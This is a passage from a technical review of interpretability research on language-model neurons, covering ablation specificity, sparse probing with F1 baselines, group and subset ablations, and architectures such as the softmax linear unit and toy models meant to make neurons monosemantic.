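| Parts of speech | 71.0 / 59.4 | 69.9 / 54.7 | 27.6 / 5.1 |
| Types of named entity | 25.9 / 12.5 | 25.9 / 12.4 | 9.2 / 1.2 |

In this model, restricting the ablation to a range was hardly more specific than removing the neurons outright, and on news topics it did slightly more damage to the other topics. But it did far less harm to general language modelling, raising perplexity by 0.7 to 2.3, compared with 10.9 to 23.6 for full ablation. These results suggest that the ranges separated the task from ordinary text much better than they separated the task's concepts from each other.

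Weighting by probability protected the other concepts very well and raised perplexity by less than 0.6 on every task. It damaged the target more than the other methods did on news topics, but on the remaining four tasks it reduced the target's accuracy by only about a third to a half as much as they did, so it is precise partly because it does less damage overall. The comparison is also imperfect because this method can change every neuron in the layer, while the other two can change only the most active 20% or 30%.

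Fereidouni and colleagues then applied the same methods to sparse autoencoders, whose units are supposed to be closer to monosemantic. Weighting by probability was more specific in the autoencoders than in the underlying models in 38 of 40 comparisons. Zeroing whole units was more specific in only 19 of 40, about what chance would produce. In one large autoencoder for Gemma, zeroing the units most active for a part of speech lowered scores by 67.6 points both on that part of speech and on the others.

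On news topics, zeroing whole units of the same autoencoder damaged all the topics about equally. The model's confidence in the right answer fell by 43.4 points on the target and 42.8 points on the others. The ablation looked selective when measured by accuracy, which fell by 67.4 points on the target and only 7.1 on the others, because most answers on the other topics stayed right despite the lower confidence. Partial suppression in autoencoders was sometimes damaging too. In a version of DeepSeek-R1, weighting by probability raised perplexity by 1.3 to 7.1 when applied to the autoencoder's units, compared with at most 0.27 when applied to the hidden state.

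Fereidouni and colleagues also tested directly whether selectivity predicts how specific an intervention is. They scored each neuron by how distinct its activation distributions were for the different concepts, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap, and averaged the scores over the layer. Gemma's hidden state scored between 0.31 and 0.41 on the five tasks, and its autoencoders between 0.39 and 0.71. Across all the models, autoencoders and tasks, the layer average correlated at 0.77 with the specificity of partial suppression and at 0.66 with that of full ablation.

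These correlations are much higher than any that Morcos and colleagues found, largely because the outcome is different. Specificity compares the damage to one concept with the damage to others, whereas Morcos and colleagues measured total damage. The correlations may also be due in large part to differences between two groups, since autoencoders tend to have both higher separability and more specific interventions than the hidden states they came from. Each data point is a whole layer on one task, so a researcher can't use the result to identify which individual neurons are safe to remove.

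## How many neurons carry a concept: sparse probing and group ablation

Selectivity scores and single-neuron ablations examine neurons one at a time, so they can't show whether a concept depends on one neuron or many. Sparse probing measures how many neurons a classifier needs to detect a concept, while group ablation measures how many the model needs to act on it. These numbers can differ because a model may not use information that a classifier can read, or may store the same information in several places.

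### How sparse probing works

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a feature of the text from a model's activations, and a *k*-sparse probe uses at most *k* neurons. Gurnee and colleagues trained such probes for more than 100 features, including languages, parts of speech and facts about people. They used seven models of the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their procedure for one feature in one layer was:

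1. Collect tokens or passages that have the feature and others that lack it, and record every neuron's activation on each.
2. Choose the *k* neurons that seem most informative.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of those *k* activations into a probability that the feature is present.
4. Score its predictions on examples that the fitting did not use.
5. Repeat for other values of *k*.

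The choice of negative examples determines what the probe can distinguish. If the feature is "this name belongs to a politician" and the negatives are random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will score well. If the dataset contains only names, a neuron that responds to politics in general will score well, because no political text appears without a politician's name. For features of a whole passage, such as its language, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the passage, so the probe cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to French in general from one that responds only to French nouns.

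Choosing the neurons is hard because there are so many sets to choose from. A layer of 10,000 neurons contains about 400 trillion sets of four. The simplest shortcut is to rank neurons by how much their average activation differs between the positive examples $P$ and the negative examples $N$:

$$s_j = \left|\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}\right|$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on example $i$. Another method, adaptive thresholding, fits a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, refits, and repeats with fewer neurons each time. The most rigorous method is an exact search, which can prove that no other set of *k* neurons fits the training data better. It is slow, so Gurnee and colleagues ran it only on the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences and stopped it after a minute.

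They scored each probe by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true positives that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table gives the average F1 over models and features, using the best layer for each, along with the running time.

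| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Largest mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest weights in a probe on many neurons | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Ranking neurons by mean difference is nearly as good as the exact search, so most researchers have little reason to use a slower method. The first row matters more for interpretation, because a probe score means little without this random baseline. Eight neurons picked at random reach 0.755, so a fair amount of information about a typical feature is available almost anywhere in a suitable layer.

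To see how widely a model spreads a feature, Gurnee and colleagues used adaptive thresholding to reduce *k* from 256 to 1 and plotted F1 at each value. If the curve is flat, a linear classifier does about as well with one neuron as with 256. If F1 is low at *k* = 1 and rises as *k* increases, no single neuron is enough. In their most extreme case, they searched for a neuron that detects false statements. Sparse probes did poorly, and performance kept improving until about 1,024 neurons, where accuracy reached 90%. They suspect that even this large probe was detecting surprise at an unexpected completion rather than falsehood.

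At *k* = 1, precision and recall help show how the neuron's feature differs from the one in the dataset. A neuron with high recall and low precision fires on the feature and on other things too, so it is either polysemantic or responsive to something broader. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower. In the largest Pythia model, the probe for passive verbs found a neuron with high recall and low precision, which fired on all the passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles that modify nouns. The probe for verbs in general found one with high precision and low recall, which fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives.

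Even a high F1 score can mislead when the other things a neuron responds to are rare in the dataset. One neuron scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but when Gurnee and colleagues counted its activations, fewer than half were on titles. The rest were on section headings. These barely lowered the score because the negative examples were random non-title tokens, very few of which come from headings.

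### Compound words

The clearest example of a misleading probe involves compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", which mean something different from their parts. Gurnee and colleagues took the thousand most common word pairs in a test corpus, discarded those in which one word strongly predicts the other, and picked 21 of the rest by hand. For each compound, they collected 2,000 short passages that end in it, 4,000 that end in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that end in its second word preceded by a different word. The probe's input was the activations at the last token.

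For each compound, many single neurons separated the positives from the negatives almost perfectly. On a wider corpus, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and also to "International Coven", the beginning of a longer phrase. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 texts that activated it most were German words beginning with "Schönhe". The probe did not reveal this because every negative example shared a word with the compound, so the neuron was never tested on the other sequences it responds to.

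The model can still recognise compounds reliably by combining several such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that fire on "social security" and mostly don't fire when only one of the two words is present. Each also fires on unrelated text, sometimes more strongly. But the three seldom fire on the same unrelated text, so the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. They believe this was the first demonstration of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

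Suppose each of the three neurons has an activation of 2 on "social security" and of up to 5 on other phrases, with no other phrase activating more than one of them. The sum is 6 on "social security" and at most 5 on anything else, so a later layer can detect the compound with a threshold of 5.5. If a researcher ablates one neuron, the sum on "social security" falls to 4 while other phrases still reach 5, so no threshold on the sum can single out "social security". The ablation seems to show that this neuron detects "social security", though the other two neurons still carry two thirds of the signal. The ablation also harms detection of every other phrase that the neuron helps detect.

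Word-pair features are well suited to sharing neurons because a token can complete only one two-word phrase at a time, so two of these features are never active together. A feature like "this text is French" can be active alongside thousands of others. It also builds up from many small pieces of evidence, which makes it harder to separate from interference. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is why some models appear to give such features a neuron of their own.

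### Layers and model size

The compound-word neurons were in early layers, and Gurnee and colleagues looked for signs of superposition there in the weights themselves. Their reasoning generalises the earlier construction with three features in two dimensions. Place $n$ mutually exclusive features at equal distances around a circle of radius $\alpha$, and let the decoder add a constant $b$ to each dot product before it replaces negative results with zero. It recovers every feature perfectly if

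$$\alpha^2\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

For 5 features, $\alpha^2$ is about 1.4 and $b$ about −0.4. For 20 features, they are about 20 and −19. More sharing therefore requires larger weights and a more negative constant to cancel interference from neighbouring features. In all seven models, the first quarter or so of the MLP layers showed this combination much more strongly than the rest. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the construction describes how a model might store features in few dimensions, not how neurons compute them, and other causes could produce similar weights.

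In middle layers, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to one broad context, such as a language, a programming language or US patent documents. One was active on the word "return" only in Go code. Ablating a French neuron mainly worsened the model's predictions on French text. The researchers think these neurons are probably monosemantic but say that proving it is extremely difficult, because any sample of text could miss a rare second feature.

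As models grew, probes needed fewer neurons on average to reach a given score, but the trend varied by feature. Facts about people and programming languages became concentrated in fewer neurons, while the representation of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. The smallest models represented some simple properties of the text more sparsely than the largest did.

Gurnee and colleagues propose two processes that have opposite effects on how many neurons a concept needs as models grow. Larger models learn rarer features, some of which get their own neuron. But larger models can also split a feature into more specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model,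 even though each neuron responds to something more specific. So needing more neurons for a concept in a larger model does not necessarily mean that those neurons are more polysemantic.

### Why a low score for one neuron is ambiguous

The same problem arises within a single model. Superposition could explain why a probe does badly with one neuron and well with several, but Gurnee and colleagues describe two other explanations. One is that the feature may be a union of finer features. They found separate neurons for five kinds of athlete, so a model could recognise athletes without any general athlete neuron. If the five kinds are equally common, a neuron that perfectly detects one of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 as a detector of athletes, which gives an F1 of 0.33. A probe with all five neurons could be perfect.

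Alternatively, the feature may be a composition of broader ones. A model with neurons for "is living", "is female" and "plays football" hardly needs a separate neuron for living female footballers. The three neurons together would detect that group well, though each would detect it poorly alone.

These arrangements make different predictions about what an ablation will break:

| Arrangement | Precision of one neuron | Recall of one neuron | What ablating one neuron affects |
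|---|---|---|---|
| Union of finer features | High | Low | One kind of athlete |
| Composition of broader features | Low | High | Everyone with that property |
| Superposition | Low | Usually higher than precision | The feature and several unrelated ones |

Low recall therefore points to a union. A researcher can confirm this by checking whether the neurons fire on different examples, since a footballer should activate the football neuron but not the baseball neuron. Composition and superposition are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the neurons fire together on the feature. All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, but so would the parts of a composition. The best evidence is probably what else each neuron responds to. If one neuron's false positives are all women, it is part of a composition, whereas unrelated phrases suggest superposition.

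Judging such evidence by eye is risky. The athlete neurons turned out to respond to almost anything about their sport, and the ice hockey neuron looked more like a neuron for Canada. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) took 120 pairs of sparse autoencoder units that often fire together and examined the tokens on which both fire. Some of these overlaps isolated a concept that neither unit isolated alone. But a language model asked whether an overlap captured what the two units had in common said yes about equally often for overlaps that held up on new text (38%) and for those that did not (37%).

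### What a high score leaves open

A probe shows only that a neuron's activation correlates with the feature. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, and ablated them one at a time while the model answered questions about those facts. The ablations had very little effect. The model may have computed the fact earlier, with these neurons responding to the result, or other neurons may have held the same information.

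Despite this limitation, one-neuron probes have become a standard benchmark. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) assembled 113 classification tasks to test whether autoencoder units make better inputs for probes than a model's ordinary activations. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) used the same tasks to compare methods of learning features, scoring each method by its best unit or its best five.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) ran the 113 tasks on eight models and then showed that a high score can mean little. They compared MLP neurons with transcoders, which are second networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output using many units that are rarely active. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Single-neuron probes had an average AUC between 0.81 and 0.86 and at least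 matched single-unit transcoder probes in every model.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then extended the compound-word test to 1,500 word pairs. The selected neurons reached an average AUC of 0.988, but the text that activated each neuron most contained the target pair in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder units.

The two results are compatible. An AUC of 0.988 means that a random negative example outranks a random positive one 1.2% of the time. If a word pair occurs once in 100,000 tokens, and ordinary text behaves like the negatives in the test, about 1,200 other tokens will activate the neuron more strongly than a typical occurrence of the pair. The most activating text will almost certainly be one of those. This is good evidence that the neurons are not dedicated to word pairs, but it does not rule out that they help detect them. The three "social security" neurons would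 probably fail the same test.

Probing results also depend on the size of the search. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP layer into many small networks called experts and send each token to only a few. They probed 12 models for 58 concepts, with *k* between 1 and 64. In the mixture-of-experts models, probes using one neuron often did nearly as well as probes using 64, while ordinary models did much worse at *k* = 1. They conclude that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic.

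That may well be true, but the method favours the experts. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best expert in the best layer, so the mixture-of-experts models had many more chances to score well. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that it received. In their sparsest model an expert receives about 6% of tokens, so it would receive around 300 of 5,000 examples, with about 75 of those reserved for the test. Routing alone can also produce a high score. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert have the feature, a probe that always predicts the feature has an F1 of 0.97, regardless of the neuron's activation.

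### Counting neurons by ablating the rest

To count the neurons that causally contribute to a behavior, a researcher can keep a small group and ablate the rest, the reverse of the usual single-neuron ablation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used pairs of prompts such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are", and "The parent", which it should continue with "is". They measured $m$, the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one.

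They ranked neurons by an estimate of each one's effect on $m$, kept the top *k*, and set the others to their mean activations. Faithfulness is the share of the model's normal preference that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{group kept}} - m_{\text{all ablated}}}{m_{\text{intact}} - m_{\text{all ablated}}}$$

If the preference is 4 in the intact model, 0 with every neuron ablated and 3.8 with only the group kept, faithfulness is 0.95. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the group and keeps the rest. Despite its name, its ideal value is 0, which means the remaining neurons cannot produce the preference without the group.

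Ablating several hundred thousand neurons one at a time would take too long, so Arora and colleagues estimated the effects with a method called RelP. It multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of $m$, or the rate at which $m$ changes with that activation. Gradients in a deep network are noisy, so RelP calculates them in a simplified copy of the model. The copy holds three quantities fixed at their values on the prompt: the attention weights, the divisor the model uses to rescale the residual stream, and the factor $1/(1+e^{-g})$ in each gated neuron.

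The simplified copy is linear except for the multiplication inside each gated neuron, where RelP halves the gradient. For example, the product $3x \times 2x$ equals 6 at $x = 1$, but its gradient is 12, so multiplying the input by the gradient without halving it would credit the neuron with twice what it produced. RelP needs one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients, the older method that raises an activation in small steps. They used the simplified copy only to choose neurons and ran every ablation on the real model.

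Both scores were nearly perfect with about 200 neurons, or 0.04% of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 MLP neurons, and about 100 were enough to control the model's choice of verb. Earlier comparisons had suggested that sparse autoencoders give much smaller circuits than neurons do. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the units and the attribution method those comparisons used. The units were coordinates of the MLP layer's summed output, which have no separate nonlinearity, and circuits built from them needed about 100 times as many units. Switching to neuron activations closed most of the gap with autoencoders, and replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the rest. The researchers found much the same pattern in two Gemma-2 models.

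The count of 200 may exclude neurons that support every sentence equally. Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant in the data, and these sentences follow four fixed templates, so such neurons will seem unnecessary if the means come from the same sentences. The count is then closer to the number of neurons that distinguish singular from plural. It may also include some neurons more than once, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron at two token positions as two units. The benchmark contains only agreement sentences, so it cannot show what else the 200 neurons do.

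If 200 neurons contributed equally, ablating one would lower the preference for the right verb by 0.5%, which would be hard to detect on the 40 test pairs that Arora and colleagues used. But neurons rarely contribute equally. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Scaling one neuron in layer 23 to between zero and twice its normal activation could change the top answer from the capital to the state (from "Austin" to "Texas", for example) on most of the questions.

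### Ablating every subset

When a group of neurons is small enough, a researcher can ablate every subset of it. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did this for groups they had discovered automatically. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts. For each prompt, they scored every neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction, and recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting graph into groups they call communities.

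One community of six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel sound after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", setting neurons to zero and measuring the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. Removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. They then kept the six, along with four neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts, and removed the other neurons in those layers, about 86,000 in total. The median divergence was only 0.053.

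To see how the six neurons work together, they took 100 prompts on which the community had passed these tests. They left the rest of the six layers at zero, except for the same four neurons, and tried all 64 subsets of the six. The table lists some of the results, with each neuron named by its layer.

| Removed from the community | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one neuron | 0.06 to 0.07 |
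| 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| All except 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except 14 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron can produce most of the six neurons' effect by itself. Restoring it when the other five are off reduces the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, which is 86% of the reduction from restoring all six. Removing it when the other five are on changes almost nothing. Both measurements are correct, but a standard single-neuron ablation includes only the second, so a researcher who ablated these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

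Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. The redundancy is stronger than it would be if the neurons simply shared the work. If the six neurons contributed equally and the divergence grew with the square of the signal removed, ablating one would raise the divergence by a thirty-sixth of 4.5, or about 0.12. The actual increase was at most about 0.01. This is probably because the model needs only a certain amount of signal to rule out words that begin with a consonant, and any more hardly changes the prediction.

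Another community, which has seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, behaves very differently. It helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, and removing one particular neuron in layer 23 raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A researcher ablating one neuron at a time would easily find this one, but might then credit it with the copying and never learn that it belongs to a group. The researcher could not have predicted either community's pattern from its size.

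It is unclear how typical these groups are. Communities of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. In a smaller version of the experiment, the figure was 9.9%, compared with 2.9% when the communities' neurons were shuffled. A language model classified 42.3% of the communities as completing common phrases such as "each other", and only 9.0% as concerning a topic. Shilov and colleagues also intervened only at the last token of each prompt. So the results are better evidence about small, frequent tasks, such as choosing a word after "an", than about broad concepts such as French.

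### Using the curve to plan an ablation

A sparse probe takes little compute, so it makes sense to run one before ablating a neuron. If F1 is much lower at *k* = 1 than at *k* = 8 or 16, and adding random neurons doesn't account for the improvement, ablating a single neuron will probably remove only part of the model's information about the concept. Finding no effect would then be uninformative. It is better to check whether the extra neurons form a union, a composition or a superposition, and then ablate them in progressively larger groups, comparing the results with those from random groups of the same size.

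A flat curve makes the best neuron a more promising target, but it does not show that the model depends on that neuron. Ten neurons with identical activations would give a perfectly flat curve, because the first carries all the information in the others, and ablating any one of them might have no effect. Gurnee and colleagues warn that sparse probes can overlook redundant neurons for this reason. To check for redundancy, the researcher can exclude the best neuron and probe again. If the score barely falls, the information is available elsewhere, as Donnelly and Roegiest found with the sentiment neuron. The researcher should then ablate the neuron both in the intact model and with its likely substitutes removed.

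A researcher can test every subset of a ten-neuron group, which takes 1,024 conditions, but cannot do so for the 200 neurons behind subject-verb agreement. For a group that large, the researcher has to sample subsets or remove neurons in order of their estimated effect.

The curve also doesn't measure off-target effects, because it counts the neurons that carry one concept without showing what other concepts those neurons carry. The neuron for "prime factors" was almost perfect at *k* = 1, but it fired most strongly on German words that were not in the probing dataset.

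## Architectures designed to make neurons monosemantic

In a standard language model, training determines which concepts share a neuron, and a researcher who ablates the neuron has to accept that overlap. The alternative is to change the model so that each neuron represents one concept. Ablations would then be much easier to interpret, because removing a neuron would remove one concept and little else. Researchers could test a new design by ablating neurons in it and in an ordinary model and comparing the on-target and off-target effects, but they have mostly measured how monosemantic the neurons look.

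### The softmax linear unit

The best-known attempt in language models came from Anthropic, whose researchers had made very little progress in understanding the first MLP layer of any model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinear function in the MLP layers. The usual function, GELU, roughly multiplies a neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that input alone. They replaced this number with a softmax, which divides a total of 1 among all the neurons in the layer. If $x$ is the list of the neurons' inputs, the softmax linear unit (SoLU) is

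$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x), \qquad \text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Each neuron's activation now depends on all the others. Suppose a layer of four neurons has inputs (4, 0, 0, 0). Since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^0$ is 1, the first neuron gets 54.6/57.6, or 0.95, of the total. The layer's activations are (3.79, 0, 0, 0), so the single large input is only slightly reduced.

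With inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), each large input gets 0.48 of the total and each small one gets 0.02, so the activations are (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02). The second large input has halved the activation of the first. The small inputs are a quarter the size of the large ones, but their activations are about one eightieth the size.

SoLU penalises features that the model spreads over several neurons. The input vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, so they could represent two equally strong features, the first with its own neuron and the second spread over four. SoLU turns the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1, while its output for the first has length 3.79. This difference creates pressure during training to give an important feature its own neuron.

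### The rating experiment

Elhage and colleagues trained SoLU models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest having about 50 billion parameters, along with ordinary models that differed only in the MLP layers. Three of the researchers rated the neurons, spending one or two minutes on each neuron reading about 20 text snippets on which it fired strongly. They marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. They saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each came from.

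In models with 1 to 40 layers, the raters marked about 35% of ordinary neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33% and 42%. The raters judged only 60 neurons from each model, so the 9-point difference at 64 layers is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. The 25-point difference in the smaller models is based on 240 neurons of each kind across four model sizes and is more than five standard errors.

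Elhage and colleagues do not know why the benefit shrank in the largest model. They suggest that its neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes. If so, SoLU may have worked as well as it did in the smaller models, and the test may have been less sensitive.

The ratings show that a larger share of SoLU neurons than of ordinary neurons have an obvious theme at high activation, which is a weaker property than monosemanticity. The raters saw few examples of text where the theme was present but the neuron did not activate, so they might have mistaken a neuron for some kinds of music for a neuron for all music. One rater, who was less willing to ignore small activations, accepted only about 20% of ordinary neurons, while the other two accepted about 40%. All three accepted about 60% of SoLU neurons.

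In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had become more pessimistic about this measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to have neurons that appear to have one meaning at high activation.

There is stronger evidence for some of their individual neurons. One neuron in the one-layer model fires on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits. Because a neuron's output in this model reaches the logits without passing through a later layer, a researcher can calculate which tokens the neuron promotes and by how much, leaving aside the final rescaling. The base64 neuron promotes fragments of random mixed-case text and suppresses common English words. If the neuron's activation at a token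 is known, the same calculation gives the effect of ablating the neuron on the logits there. This confirms what the neuron does to the output, but a researcher would still have to check whether it also fires weakly on other kinds of text.

### The LayerNorm problem

Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU, a step that subtracts the average of the layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. With the LayerNorm, every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 5% smaller and 5% larger, a difference in loss of about 0.01 nats in most cases. The ratings above are for models with the LayerNorm.

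The researchers originally thought that LayerNorm would help by keeping the activations at a convenient scale. They came to suspect that it also lets superposition back in. LayerNorm gives the same output if every activation in the layer shrinks by the same factor. If SoLU suppresses a feature because the model has spread it over many neurons, and nothing stronger is present, LayerNorm restores it to full strength. The denominator of the softmax is the same for every neuron, so it cancels out:

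$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

The denominator therefore doesn't affect the model's predictions, but it does affect what the raters saw, because they looked at activations from before the LayerNorm.

The function $x e^x$ grows much faster than $x$. An input of 4 is twice an input of 2, but it produces an activation almost 15 times as large. So a feature with its own neuron overwhelms one spread across several neurons when both are present, and the spread-out feature has a strong effect only when it is alone. Elhage and colleagues describe this as two tiers of features.

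They tested the idea on a neuron that seems to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when describing body parts. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples from across the full range of activations by whether they fitted this description. Examples that did not fit were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it, mainly at low activations. The sorting was informal and unblinded, but the researcher considered the effect too striking to be an artefact. The team got the same impression from looking at other neurons.

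The harm from ablating a neuron depends partly on how common its weak activations are. Suppose that, after the LayerNorm, a hypothetical neuron is at 4 on body-part words, which make up one token in 1,000, at 0.2 on unrelated features in one token in five, and at 0 otherwise. The raters would have called this neuron clean. But if harm is proportional to the activation removed, ablating the neuron does ten times as much total harm on the unrelated text as on the body-part words. If harm grows with the square of the activation, the unrelated text still accounts for a third of the total.

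A researcher also has to decide whether to ablate the neuron before or after the LayerNorm. In an example layer of 16 neurons, one neuron has an input of 4 and represents one feature, four neurons have inputs of 2 and jointly represent another, and the other 11 are silent. The table ignores the scaling constants that a LayerNorm normally learns.

| Stage | Strong neuron | Each of the four | Each silent neuron |
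|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After SoLU | 2.30 | 0.16 | 0 |
| After LayerNorm | 3.85 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| After LayerNorm, with the strong neuron zeroed before it | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

In the intact layer, the four neurons differ from the silent ones by only 0.28, so later layers receive hardly any of the second feature. Zeroing the strong neuron before the LayerNorm lowers the standard deviation and raises the difference to 2.31. The ablation therefore removes one feature and amplifies another about eightfold. Any change in the model's predictions would combine the two effects, even though the strong neuron is monosemantic.

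Zeroing a neuron after the LayerNorm is better for testing a claim about that neuron alone, because zeroing it before the LayerNorm can also amplify the layer's other neurons. This amplification would normally be smaller in a layer with thousands of neurons, but it is greatest when a few neurons dominate the layer, which SoLU encourages.

Elhage and colleagues report no ablations of single neurons, so their work does not establish whether SoLU makes ablations more specific. A good test would be to zero each neuron after the LayerNorm and compare the effects on text that fits its label and text that doesn't, in both SoLU and ordinary models. Another useful test would be to zero a neuron only where its activation is weak. If that raised the loss on text unrelated to the label, the weak activations would be contributing to the model's predictions in ways the label doesn't describe.

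The performance figures are indirect evidence for superposition. The model got worse when SoLU discouraged spread-out features and recovered when LayerNorm let them through, as one would expect if it needed more features than it had neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial, which seems right, since LayerNorm may also have helped for the more ordinary reason they first had in mind.

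### Toy models with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so nobody can be sure that a neuron represents only one. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) avoided this problem by creating the features themselves. They randomly compressed 512 possible features, about eight of which were active in each input, into 64 numbers. A small network with a single layer of usually 1,024 neurons then had to recover the original features.

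They then activated one feature at a time at full strength and scored each neuron by the share of its total response that came from its favourite feature. If $h_i(F_j)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ when only feature $j$ is present, the score is

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0, h_i(F_j))}$$

The score's denominator includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. A neuron that responds equally to two features scores 0.5. Jermyn and colleagues called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

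"Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models" shows that networks with the same loss can have very different neurons. Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made some networks mostly polysemantic and others mostly monosemantic. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and another five had two. So at least on this task, a network's loss does not indicate how polysemantic it is, and a more monosemantic network can be chosen without increasing the loss.

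The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases (the bias is the constant a neuron adds to its weighted input). With 512 features in 64 dimensions, every feature interferes slightly with neurons meant for others, and a negative bias keeps a neuron inactive unless its input is large enough to suggest that its own feature is present. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the biases near −1, which made every neuron inactive, and slowly moved them towards zero until the neurons began to fire and learn. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with a similar loss.

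Even these networks kept a small group of polysemantic neurons, which responded to most features. There were 33 when the input had 32 dimensions, 65 when it had 64, and 130 when it had 128. Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons mainly compute a linear function that adjusts the network's confidence in its output. Ablating one of them should therefore slightly disturb many features, even in a network that is monosemantic by most standards.

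The method also depends on the features being rare. Monosemantic neurons became less common as the number of active features per input approached the number of input dimensions, and they almost disappeared at twice that number. On a harder task, computing absolute values, negative starting biases were not enough by themselves. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU in their toy models, but stopped without clear results because the networks behaved so differently.

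The score $r_i$ describes activations, so it does not measure ablation specificity. It also comes from inputs with one feature, whereas a normal input has about eight. The combined interference from several features can push a neuron over its threshold even when none of them could alone, so a neuron with a perfect score may still fire on inputs that lack its feature. An experimenter could easily measure specificity in such a model by zeroing one neuron and recording the change in error for each of the 512 features.

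### Sparse weights and experts

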